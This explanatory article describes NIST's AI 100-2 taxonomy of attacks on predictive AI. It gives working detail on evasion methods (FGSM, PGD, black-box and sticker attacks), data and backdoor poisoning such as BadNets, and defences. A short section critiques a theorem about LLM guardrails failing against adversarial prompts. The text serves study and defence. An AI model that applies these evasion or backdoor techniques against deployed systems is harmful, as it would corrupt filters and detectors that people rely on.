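# The NIST classification of attacks on predictive AI: evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks in the AI 100-2 report led by Apostol Vassilev

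## What the report is and how it sorts attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. For example, a spammer might reword a message until a filter lets it through, or someone might slip false examples into the filter's training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference report on the subject, numbered NIST AI 100-2. Its latest finished edition is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

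The report covers predictive and generative AI in separate chapters. Predictive AI, or PredAI, takes an input and outputs a class or a number, such as spam or not spam, a credit score, or the type of a road sign. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. Predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI when Vassilev and colleagues wrote, and the chapter on them covers three families of attack. Evasion attacks change the input to a trained model, poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model, and privacy attacks extract information about either.

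The report's main purpose is to give machine learning researchers and cybersecurity specialists a shared vocabulary, because they often use different words for the same thing. NIST offers it as voluntary guidance that creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. Its authors don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, since they think the answer depends too heavily on the application. They leave out ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run a model, as well as failures that no attacker caused, such as inaccuracy. They also didn't try to cover the whole literature, which by their count grew by more than 11,354 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

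### Authors and editions

Apostol Vassilev, the first-named author, is a computer scientist in NIST's Computer Security Division. The order of names doesn't reliably show who did what, though. Alina Oprea, a professor at Northeastern University, is listed first on the 2023 draft, and the 2025 edition states that its six authors contributed equally.

The report began as a draft taxonomy, NISTIR 8269, which NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released in October 2019. Oprea and Vassilev replaced it with a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023). The first finished edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), came out that January with two more authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, then at Robust Intelligence. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined them for the March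 2025 edition. According to NIST, its revisions included a restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks.

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor under a new number, Special Publication 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST's page for the draft lists all six authors except Anderson. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or running programs, and mentions a new index for such attacks. The announcement has nothing specific about the chapter on predictive AI.

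The draft also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier editions use "AI". The term seems to be the agency's choice more than the authors', since NIST also uses it as the title of a general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it last changed in September 2026. Otherwise, the draft's abstract repeats the 2025 abstract almost word for word.

### How a predictive model learns

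A predictive model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The notation f(x; θ) means the model's output on an input x when its parameters have the values θ. In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, the developer starts with training examples that each pair an input with the correct answer, or label. The examples might be a few hundred thousand emails, each marked "spam" or "legitimate". The task is called classification when the labels are categories and regression when they are continuous quantities.

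The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. It is small when the output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n].

To find them, the training program computes the gradient of L, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again, and repeats this many thousands of times. Once the model does well on examples it has not seen, the developer deploys it, and it starts to label new inputs that come without correct answers.

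An attacker can exploit both halves of this procedure. The parameters depend on every training example, so anyone who can write some of the examples can influence them. An attacker who knows the model can also compute slopes for the input, find which small change to an email or a photograph would raise the loss fastest, and make that change.

### The dimensions of the classification

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The same scheme applies whether the data are images, text, audio, video or network traffic.

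Poisoning attacks happen in the training stage. Evasion and privacy attacks happen in the deployment stage, when the model is finished and the attacker can only feed it inputs or study its answers. According to the report, data poisoning can affect every style of learning, while model poisoning is most common in federated learning and in the supply chain. In federated learning, many clients train a model jointly by sending updates to a server that combines them. In the supply chain, a supplier of model technology may add malicious code.

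The report classifies attackers' goals using the three properties that security analysts generally want a system to keep. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants instead of correct ones. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

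There are six capabilities:

| Capability | What it means for the attacker | Attacks that involve it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Can insert or alter some of the training samples | Data poisoning |
| Model control | Can alter the parameters, or send harmful updates in federated learning | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Can alter the inputs that reach the deployed model | Evasion, backdoor poisoning |
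| Label limit | Can alter training samples but not their labels | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | Can alter the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | Backdoor poisoning |
| Query access | Can send inputs to the model and see its answers | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, many privacy attacks |

Label limit restricts the attacker, while the other items on this list are powers. It belongs there because an attack that works without changing the labels is harder to notice, since a person who checks the training set by eye finds every sample correctly labelled. Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input later switches on. In its standard form, the attacker needs some control over both the training data and the later inputs, and the authors know of no other attack with that requirement.

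Attackers vary in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture and, in a thorough test, its defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and typically has only query access. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may have data resembling the training data. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but studying white-box attacks shows how a system or a defence holds up in the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical because the attacker uses the same interface as ordinary customers.

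The report's main diagram combines the attacker's goals and capabilities in three separate circles, one for each goal. Each circle has the goal's name in the centre and the capabilities in an outer ring, with labels for the attacks that each capability, or combination of capabilities, makes possible. Query access, for example, appears on all three rings. An attacker with only that capability could use energy-latency attacks against availability, black-box evasion against integrity, and model extraction and several ways of learning about the training data against privacy.

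Each attack also has an identifier, so that other documents can cite it exactly. The first two digits give the broad class, with NISTAML.01 for availability, NISTAML.02 for integrity and NISTAML.03 for privacy. A third digit gives the specific attack, as in NISTAML.022 for evasion. The index of identifiers begins on page x of the report. In June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error on that page, which it plans to correct in a later revision.

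### One spam filter under four attacks

Suppose that a company runs a spam filter which it retrains every week on messages that its users have marked as spam or legitimate.

A spammer who sends variants of an advertisement to a test account, and keeps the wording that gets past the spam filter, is carrying out evasion. The attack takes place at the deployment stage, and its goal is an integrity violation because the spammer wants one particular wrong answer. The spammer controls the input and can see which messages get through but knows nothing about the model, so this is black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). If the spammer had a stolen copy of the filter, they could compute the best changes directly, and the attack would be white-box evasion (NISTAML.022).

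If a rival company opens thousands of accounts and marks ordinary business mail as spam, the next week's model will learn from those false labels and start to block real messages everywhere. This is data poisoning, NISTAML.013. It happens during training and requires training data control, including control of the labels. The goal is an availability breakdown, in which the filter blocks invoices and job offers at random and the filter's operator has to switch it off.

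An investigator might want to know whether a certain confidential email was among the filter's training messages. If the filter reports a confidence score, the investigator can submit the email and check whether its score is unusually high compared with the scores for similar messages outside the training data. This attack is called membership inference (NISTAML.033), a privacy compromise at deployment that uses query access.

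An energy-latency attack, NISTAML.014, also needs only query access. The attacker looks for inputs that require far more computation than normal ones. For a language-based filter, these could be messages full of rare character strings, which the software breaks into many more pieces than it would ordinary words. Enough of them would slow the filter, delay everyone's mail and raise the electricity bill, even if the filter labelled every message correctly. Vassilev and colleagues count this as a recent type of availability attack, which researchers have built for neural networks across many image and language tasks.

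The rival who supplies false labels and the attacker who sends messages that are slow to process both want to make the filter unusable, but the company would need a different defense against each. Vetting the training data could help against the false labels and capping the processing time per message could help against the slow messages, but neither defense works against the other attack.

### Where the categories overlap

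Several attacks appear in more than one of the diagram's three circles, even though the circles do not touch. Model poisoning has three identifiers: NISTAML.011 when the goal is to break the system's availability, NISTAML.026 when it is to violate integrity, and NISTAML.051 under a further heading for supply-chain attacks. That last heading describes how the attack arrives rather than its goal, so a tampered model from a supplier could fit all three entries at once.

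Model poisoning has separate identifiers under availability and integrity, but clean-label poisoning has the same identifier, NISTAML.012, under both. An organisation that logs incidents by identifier alone would therefore know the goal of a model poisoning attack but not of a clean-label one. The text mentions attribute inference, in which the attacker works out a sensitive fact about a person in the training data, but the predictive index has no entry for it.

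The difference between availability and integrity attacks is also a matter of degree. Poisoning that makes a filter mislabel one sender's messages is an integrity violation, but it becomes an availability breakdown if the filter mislabels nearly everyone's.

"Privacy" is the broadest of the three terms. It usually concerns people, but here it also covers the secrecy of the model, so copying a company's classifier through its public interface counts as a privacy attack even if the training data contain nothing personal. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional security taxonomies would classify this under "confidentiality", but they keep "privacy" because their field has tended to use it. They limit the category to leaks at deployment and warn that encryption during training does not prevent these leaks, because a model's answers can still reveal something about training data that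 nobody else ever saw.

### Defences without proofs

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and this shapes how Vassilev and colleagues write about defences. They call the missing proofs "information-theoretic", using the term more loosely than cryptographers do. In cryptography, it means security even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Most everyday encryption lacks that too and relies instead on problems that are very hard to compute, but machine learning mostly lacks even this weaker kind of proof. Researchers have also begun to prove limits on how well common defences can work.

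Most mitigations, the report's word for defences that reduce a risk without necessarily removing it, are therefore empirical. Developers adopt them because they appear to work, and a better attack may defeat them. Some have mathematical guarantees, but these are narrower than security in general. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much one record can change an algorithm's output.

When NIST released the January 2024 edition, Vassilev said that the available defences lacked robust assurances, that the theoretical problems of securing AI algorithms remained unsolved, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was "selling snake oil".

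In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Vassilev that, in his words, there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep a chatbot from, for example, giving instructions for a weapon. Vassilev first gave the argument in a sole-authored preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and the journal version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

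Vassilev considers a system built on a large language model, with a policy that determines which prompts to block. He represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof holds. If prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to the front of one makes another, longer one. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement it will never verify, whatever proof it receives.

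The method comes from Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts x, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose a program goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n. If it printed a prompt, that would contradict the statement proved about that prompt. So it never prints one, and the checker never verifies the statement for any blocked prompt.

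Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the theorem. The truths that the checker cannot verify are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and they concern prompts that the policy, by the paper's own definition, already blocks. The theorem would hold even for a guardrail that refused every prompt, although no prompt would get past it. The version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, has another weakness. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, so the checker should not verify it.

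The paper hardly covers predictive models. Vassilev claims that the results hold for every architecture, since all AI systems compute, but restricts them to systems that contain undesirable information someone could extract by prompting. A spam filter or an image classifier does not hold such information behind a policy. It fails by giving a wrong label or by leaking facts about its training, and the theorem applies to neither. The only connection is that developers often use a classifier as a guardrail. A classifier that sorts prompts into allowed and forbidden is a predictive model, and getting a forbidden prompt past it is an evasion attack, but even there the theorem gives no reason to expect a wrong label.

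The claim about guardrails may well be true for other reasons. Vassilev cites a large public competition, reported in 2025, in which most single attacks on language-model agents failed, but attackers who kept trying got nearly every agent to break its rules. In NIST's announcement, he advises having testers keep looking for new attacks, updating the guardrails with whatever they find, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is based on that sort of experience and does not depend on the theorem. He says the aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

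## Evasion: changing the input to a trained model

Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an adversarial example. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but it makes the model give a different answer.

Vassilev and colleagues trace research on evasion back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004, two groups showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers used in spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when teams led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found how to build these examples from a model's gradients. Szegedy's team, which coined the term "adversarial examples", showed that the method worked on deep neural networks that classify images.

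### The white-box attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose that the attacker knows the model's parameters θ and has an input x which the model labels correctly. Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise the size of δ, subject to f(x + δ; θ) = t.

This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do.

There are three common ways to measure the size of δ. The ℓ₀ measure counts how many input values changed, ℓ₂ is straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any input value. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 on a photograph lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 4 of its 255 steps.

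Many later attacks fix a limit ε on the change and then try to make the model's loss as large as possible within it. The fast gradient sign method, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here L is the loss on this one input, and ∇ₓL lists the slope of L with respect to each input value while the parameters stay fixed. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, so every input value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

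A linear classifier shows why small changes to an input can work so well. Suppose a spam filter multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. An attacker takes a message that scores 0.15, lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.02, and raises every other input by 0.02. Each change takes only 0.0002 off the score, but together they take off 0.2, and the score falls to −0.05. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.006. A photograph has far more than 1,000 inputs, so an attacker can combine many more small changes.

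In a deep network the slopes change as the input moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fast gradient step with a smaller step size α:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ))].

After each step, if an input has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. The program then recomputes the slopes at the new point.

The Carlini-Wagner attack balances keeping the change small against getting the target label. It works with all three measures of size and defeated an early defence called defensive distillation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built "universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause misclassification when added to most images. The same pattern often works on networks with different architectures.

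### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker who can only send queries cannot compute the slopes directly, but can estimate them if the system returns confidence scores. The attacker nudges one input up, then down, and compares the two scores. Repeating this for every input takes 2,000 queries per step for the 1,000-input filter and 300,000 for a photograph with about 150,000 colour values. Practical score-based attacks therefore use shortcuts, such as nudging many inputs at once in random directions.

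When a system returns only a label, an attacker can use the Boundary Attack. It starts from an input that the model already labels wrongly and moves it towards the original in small random steps, discarding any step that brings back the correct label. It ends with an input very close to the original that the model still labels wrongly. HopSkipJumpAttack needs fewer queries because it uses the labels near the boundary, where the model's label changes, to estimate a useful direction to move in.

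Vassilev and colleagues consider the number of queries the main difficulty for black-box attackers, and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. They cite only one paper for this figure, on Bayesian optimisation, so it is better read as what a good method can do than as an average over the field.

An attacker can also avoid most or all queries to the target by training a substitute model, running a white-box attack on the substitute, and sending the results to the real system. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Demontis and colleagues found that how well an attack transfers to the target depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Researchers used a substitute model to help them evade Proofpoint's email protection. Model extraction, which the report treats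 as a privacy attack, can produce a substitute that is closer to the target.

### Inputs that the attacker cannot change freely

The attacks above assume that an attacker can change any part of the input by any small amount. That is roughly true of an image file but not of a computer program. Malware has to keep working after the attacker alters it, and arbitrary changes to its bytes would probably break it. Network traffic is also constrained because its features depend on one another, so sending more packets changes other features too. Two groups tried methods from image classification on security data and found that the methods produced examples that could not exist.

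Even when a set of feature values is possible, the attacker still has to build a real program that has those values. Pierazzi and colleagues did this for Android malware. In text, an attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount such as 0.02, and any substitution should keep the sentence's meaning.

Attacks on physical objects face other constraints. Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misclassify real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Such an attacker controls the sign's surface but not the distance, viewing angle, light or camera, so a perturbation that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels would fail as soon as the car moved. One remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to simulate many views of the object and search for a change that raises the average loss across them. Object detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because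 they examine many overlapping boxes at different scales, and the attacker has to succeed in several of them.

### Evasion in the wild

Vassilev and colleagues also describe real cases of evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. The figure counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Unlike the methods above, none of the tactics described in these cases involved small calculated changes to an image.

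The report's other main case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a known brand's website to steal passwords. The case comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023). Hyrum Anderson is also an author of the NIST report. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese's team found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, and that the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

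The figure of 100 matches the study, whose authors released screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The figure of 4,600 does not match what Apruzzese reported when he presented the work in February 2023, which was about 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone. The smaller number may refer to part of that set. Two later papers that Apruzzese co-wrote also give a figure of over 9,000, but describe the pages as evasions or false negatives instead of uncertain cases.

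Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues examined only a small subset of the rest, so dividing 100 by either number would not give the rate of adversarial attacks.

The list of methods needs a similar correction. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the original counts for the 100 pages. The most common tactic was changing the style of the company's name, with 25, followed by blurry logos with 23 and cropping with 20. Masking appeared only 3 times. Two researchers inferred these tactics by looking at the pages and could not confirm them with the phishers.

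A phishing page that evades a detector must still deceive a person. In an experiment with 470 participants, Yuan and colleagues tested four kinds of phishing page altered to evade their own detector. Three kinds deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did, but people spotted the fourth, which had added typos, more often. They also spotted real phishing pages that had evaded a detector more easily than ordinary ones. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed such pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised other pages.

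### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue from such cases that researchers have concentrated on the wrong kind of attacker. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts leave out the attacker's time, which may be the larger expense. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences in 2019–2021, only three gave any cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

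They add that attackers face whole systems, and the model is only one part. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. An attacker may get no immediate answer, which leaves nothing to guide a score-based or label-based search. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends this argument to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders cannot normally query, and concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits there.

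Vassilev and colleagues study white-box attacks as a worst case, so their reason would stand even if few real attackers used them.

The evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot prove the claim. Its phishing sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about and sent to analysts, so it would have excluded any page optimised well enough to look clearly harmless.

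Their argument about cost is more convincing. If a blurred logo gets through, a phisher has little reason to pay for anything more elaborate. Worst-case testing can also miss such tricks, because it finds the worst input only among the changes that the tester allows. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 4/255 per colour value may still fail when someone crops the logo, because cropping goes far beyond that limit. Gradient attacks are still the right way to test whether a defence works as its designers claim, but a company that runs a phishing detector should probably start with the tricks already in its queue.

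The two kinds of attacker are also more alike than the debate implies. For one test, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes an attacker who searches in much the same way as a gradient attack but tries random changes and keeps the best one. An attacker who can see the scores can therefore do the same optimisation by guessing, but more slowly.

### Defences that failed

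Many published defences looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr later showed that detecting such examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector does not make the problem easier.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and circumvented seven. Those seven hid the slopes without removing the adversarial examples. For example, suppose a classifier rounds every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the slopes are zero and PGD has no direction to follow, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. An attacker can get round this by keeping the rounding when computing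 the model's answer and ignoring it when computing the slopes.

Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which take account of how each defence works. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence design such attacks against it, since withstanding a set of well-known attacks proves little. Vassilev and colleagues agree, but note that trying hard to break one's own work takes a lot of time, so many evaluations are weak.

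### Three defences that have held up better

Vassilev and colleagues consider three classes of defence resilient. The first, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the training program solves two nested problems:

choose θ to minimise the average, over the training examples, of the largest loss that any change within ε can cause.

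For each batch of examples, adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. A stronger attack during training produces a more resilient model, but a ten-step attack raises the number of gradient computations per batch from one to about eleven. The model also usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a new attack may still succeed.

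Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. If the model gives that label with probability p under noise, then no change with an ℓ₂ size below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so in practice the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

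That radius is small. If a photograph has 150,000 colour values, each between 0 and 1 in 255 steps, an attacker can reach an ℓ₂ distance of 0.64 by changing every value equally by less than half a step. More noise enlarges the radius for a given p, but it also lowers p by making the image harder to classify. The method therefore reduces accuracy and certifies only some of the inputs.

Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the answer. One technique tracks the range of values through the model. In the linear filter above, if each input can move by 0.01, the score must stay between 0.05 and 0.25, so the message is still classified as spam. If each can move by 0.02, the range runs from −0.05 to 0.35 and the proof fails. For deep networks these ranges are approximate and can become so wide that the verifier cannot certify even a safe input. Exact methods such as Reluplex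 avoid this by using a logical solver to search through the network's possible states, but the number of states grows very quickly, and Reluplex handled only small networks. Later systems handle larger networks, but they still need a lot of computation and support only some mathematical operations, which restricts their use.

### Accuracy, robustness and how to measure them

All three defences involve trade-offs, and Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to compare models on accuracy and robustness together, using Pareto optimality. By this standard, a model is a poor choice if another is better on one property and no worse on the other. Usually no single remaining model is best, so the organisation has to decide which property it values more. Training for robustness can also make a model's results less fair, which complicates the choice.

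*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes tests of models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, and PGD, which ran for 100 steps.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
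|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (Mo, 2022) | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| WRN-50-2 (Chen, 2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| Swin-B (Rodríguez-Muñoz, 2024) | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S (Singh, 2023) | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

A few RobustBench models score higher than ConvNeXt-S, but it is among the stronger ones, and the attack still made it misclassify more than a quarter of the photographs it had classified correctly. The two Swin-B models have the same number of parameters, but the later one is much better in every column, so better training can improve both accuracy and robustness. The choice between the later Swin-B and ConvNeXt-S is less clear, and a difference of half a percentage point on 1,000 images is five photographs.

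Measured robustness also depends on the attack used. WRN-50-2 appears six points more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack, so a developer who ran only PGD would overestimate its robustness.

These results support Vassilev and colleagues' view that resisting evasion without losing accuracy is an open problem. They also complain that results from different papers can't be compared because the papers use different assumptions. This is now less true of image classifiers, for which RobustBench offers common tests. Those tests cover small changes to pixels and would be little help in judging whether a model can detect a phishing page with a restyled company name.

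Automated attackers could eventually make adaptive testing much less work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published image defences without human help, a task chosen partly because an agent that mastered it would be producing real research results. In March 2025 the paper described the task as hard for the language models of the time but not out of reach. Models have improved a great deal since then, and may quickly break a defence that has survived only its designers' own attacks.

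## Poisoning: corrupting the training data or the model

A poisoning attack changes what a model learns, unlike an evasion attack, which leaves the model as it is. The first known example dates from 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed fake network traffic to Polygraph, a program for recognising computer worms, so that it learned the wrong patterns for them. Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning.

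### Availability poisoning

Here the attacker wants to make the model useless for everyone. Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter by sending it spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate messages.

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker adds training samples with wrong labels. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, but may have to supply a large share of the training set, because the correctly labeled samples outweigh a few mislabeled ones.

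An attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm can search for the most damaging sample. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, wrote this search as two nested problems:

choose x′ to maximise the loss of θ* on a separate validation set,

where θ* minimises the training loss on the original data plus x′.

The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attacker's. The program copies a sample from one class, gives it the other class's label and retrains the model. It then computes which small change to the sample would raise the validation loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with only 100 training samples, one altered sample raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, though the effect varied a lot between runs.

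An increase in errors that large also reveals the attack, because a developer who tests the model on trusted samples will see its accuracy fall. By then the developer has trained a bad model and may have deployed it, so many defences try to prevent the damage during training.

Data sanitization removes suspicious samples before training, assuming that poisoned samples differ from ordinary ones. Nelson's team proposed testing each sample and discarding it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This takes a lot of computation, and later methods look for outliers or unusual clusters instead. Robust training changes the learning algorithm so that a few bad samples have less influence. For example, the TRIM method trains a model, drops the samples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It drops as many samples as the developer expects to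 be poisoned.

### Targeted poisoning

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs. Overall accuracy barely changes, so monitoring it reveals little. An attacker who controls the labels can simply insert several copies of the target with the wrong label. Researchers therefore concentrate on the harder clean-label version, in which every poisoned sample has its correct label.

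One clean-label method, by Shafahi and colleagues, is feature collision. The attacker slightly changes a photograph of a dog until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular cat photograph. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". After training on the photograph with that label, the network tends to label the cat "dog" as well.

Subpopulation attacks target a whole group of similar inputs, such as all mail from small building firms, including future messages. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced them. Alina Oprea co-wrote both that paper and the NIST report. In one experiment, 126 mislabelled images raised the error rate to 74% on one group in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, while accuracy on the other images stayed about the same.

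They also proved an impossibility result, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as a reason targeted poisoning is so hard to defend against. Suppose that n training samples fall into k separate groups, and that the learner labels each group using only the samples in it. Then some attack with at most n/k samples changes the learned classifier more than half the time. With 10,000 messages in 100 groups, 100 false samples would be enough. The smallest group has at most n/k members, so the attacker can match each genuine sample in it with a similar one that has the opposite label. An algorithm that looks only inside the group cannot tell which half is genuine.

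The theorem depends on learners making such group-by-group decisions. Earlier work shows that nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models do, but the evidence for neural networks is only experimental. Jagielski and colleagues note that their attacks never reduced a group's accuracy to zero, even with two poisoned samples for every genuine one. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) likewise reports that the strongest attacks can poison some groups in a standard census dataset much more easily than others. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. People could check a carefully labelled validation set for unusual errors, although they would need to know which groups to look at.

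Existing defences gave mixed results. On face photographs, TRIM removed all the damage to one group but none of the damage to another. Activation Clustering, which sorts training samples by the network's internal response to them, found every poisoned face, but it also discarded a quarter of the training set and reduced the damage to the group only from 22 percentage points to 19. In a small artificial example, TRIM made the results worse because the false samples outnumbered the genuine ones, so the genuine ones had the higher loss and TRIM discarded them.

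Against targeted poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues fall back largely on ordinary security. They recommend controlling who can change the data, validating it, and keeping records that show where it came from and that nobody has altered it. Differential privacy offers partial protection but reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Backdoors and the BadNets experiments

A backdoored model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what the NIST report counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In their scenario, a customer pays a company to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on images the company has never seen. The company is the attacker and can change the training data, the training settings or the network's parameters.

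Their first experiments used handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed its label, for example from 1 to 5. They then trained the network on the original images and the copies. They tried all 90 pairs of true and false labels. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on the original images. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time.

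They then trained a detector of US road signs to read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was present:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

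The attack also worked outdoors, on a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note. A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably accept these models. One who checked each class might ask why the bomb version had become 12 points worse at recognising speed-limit signs.

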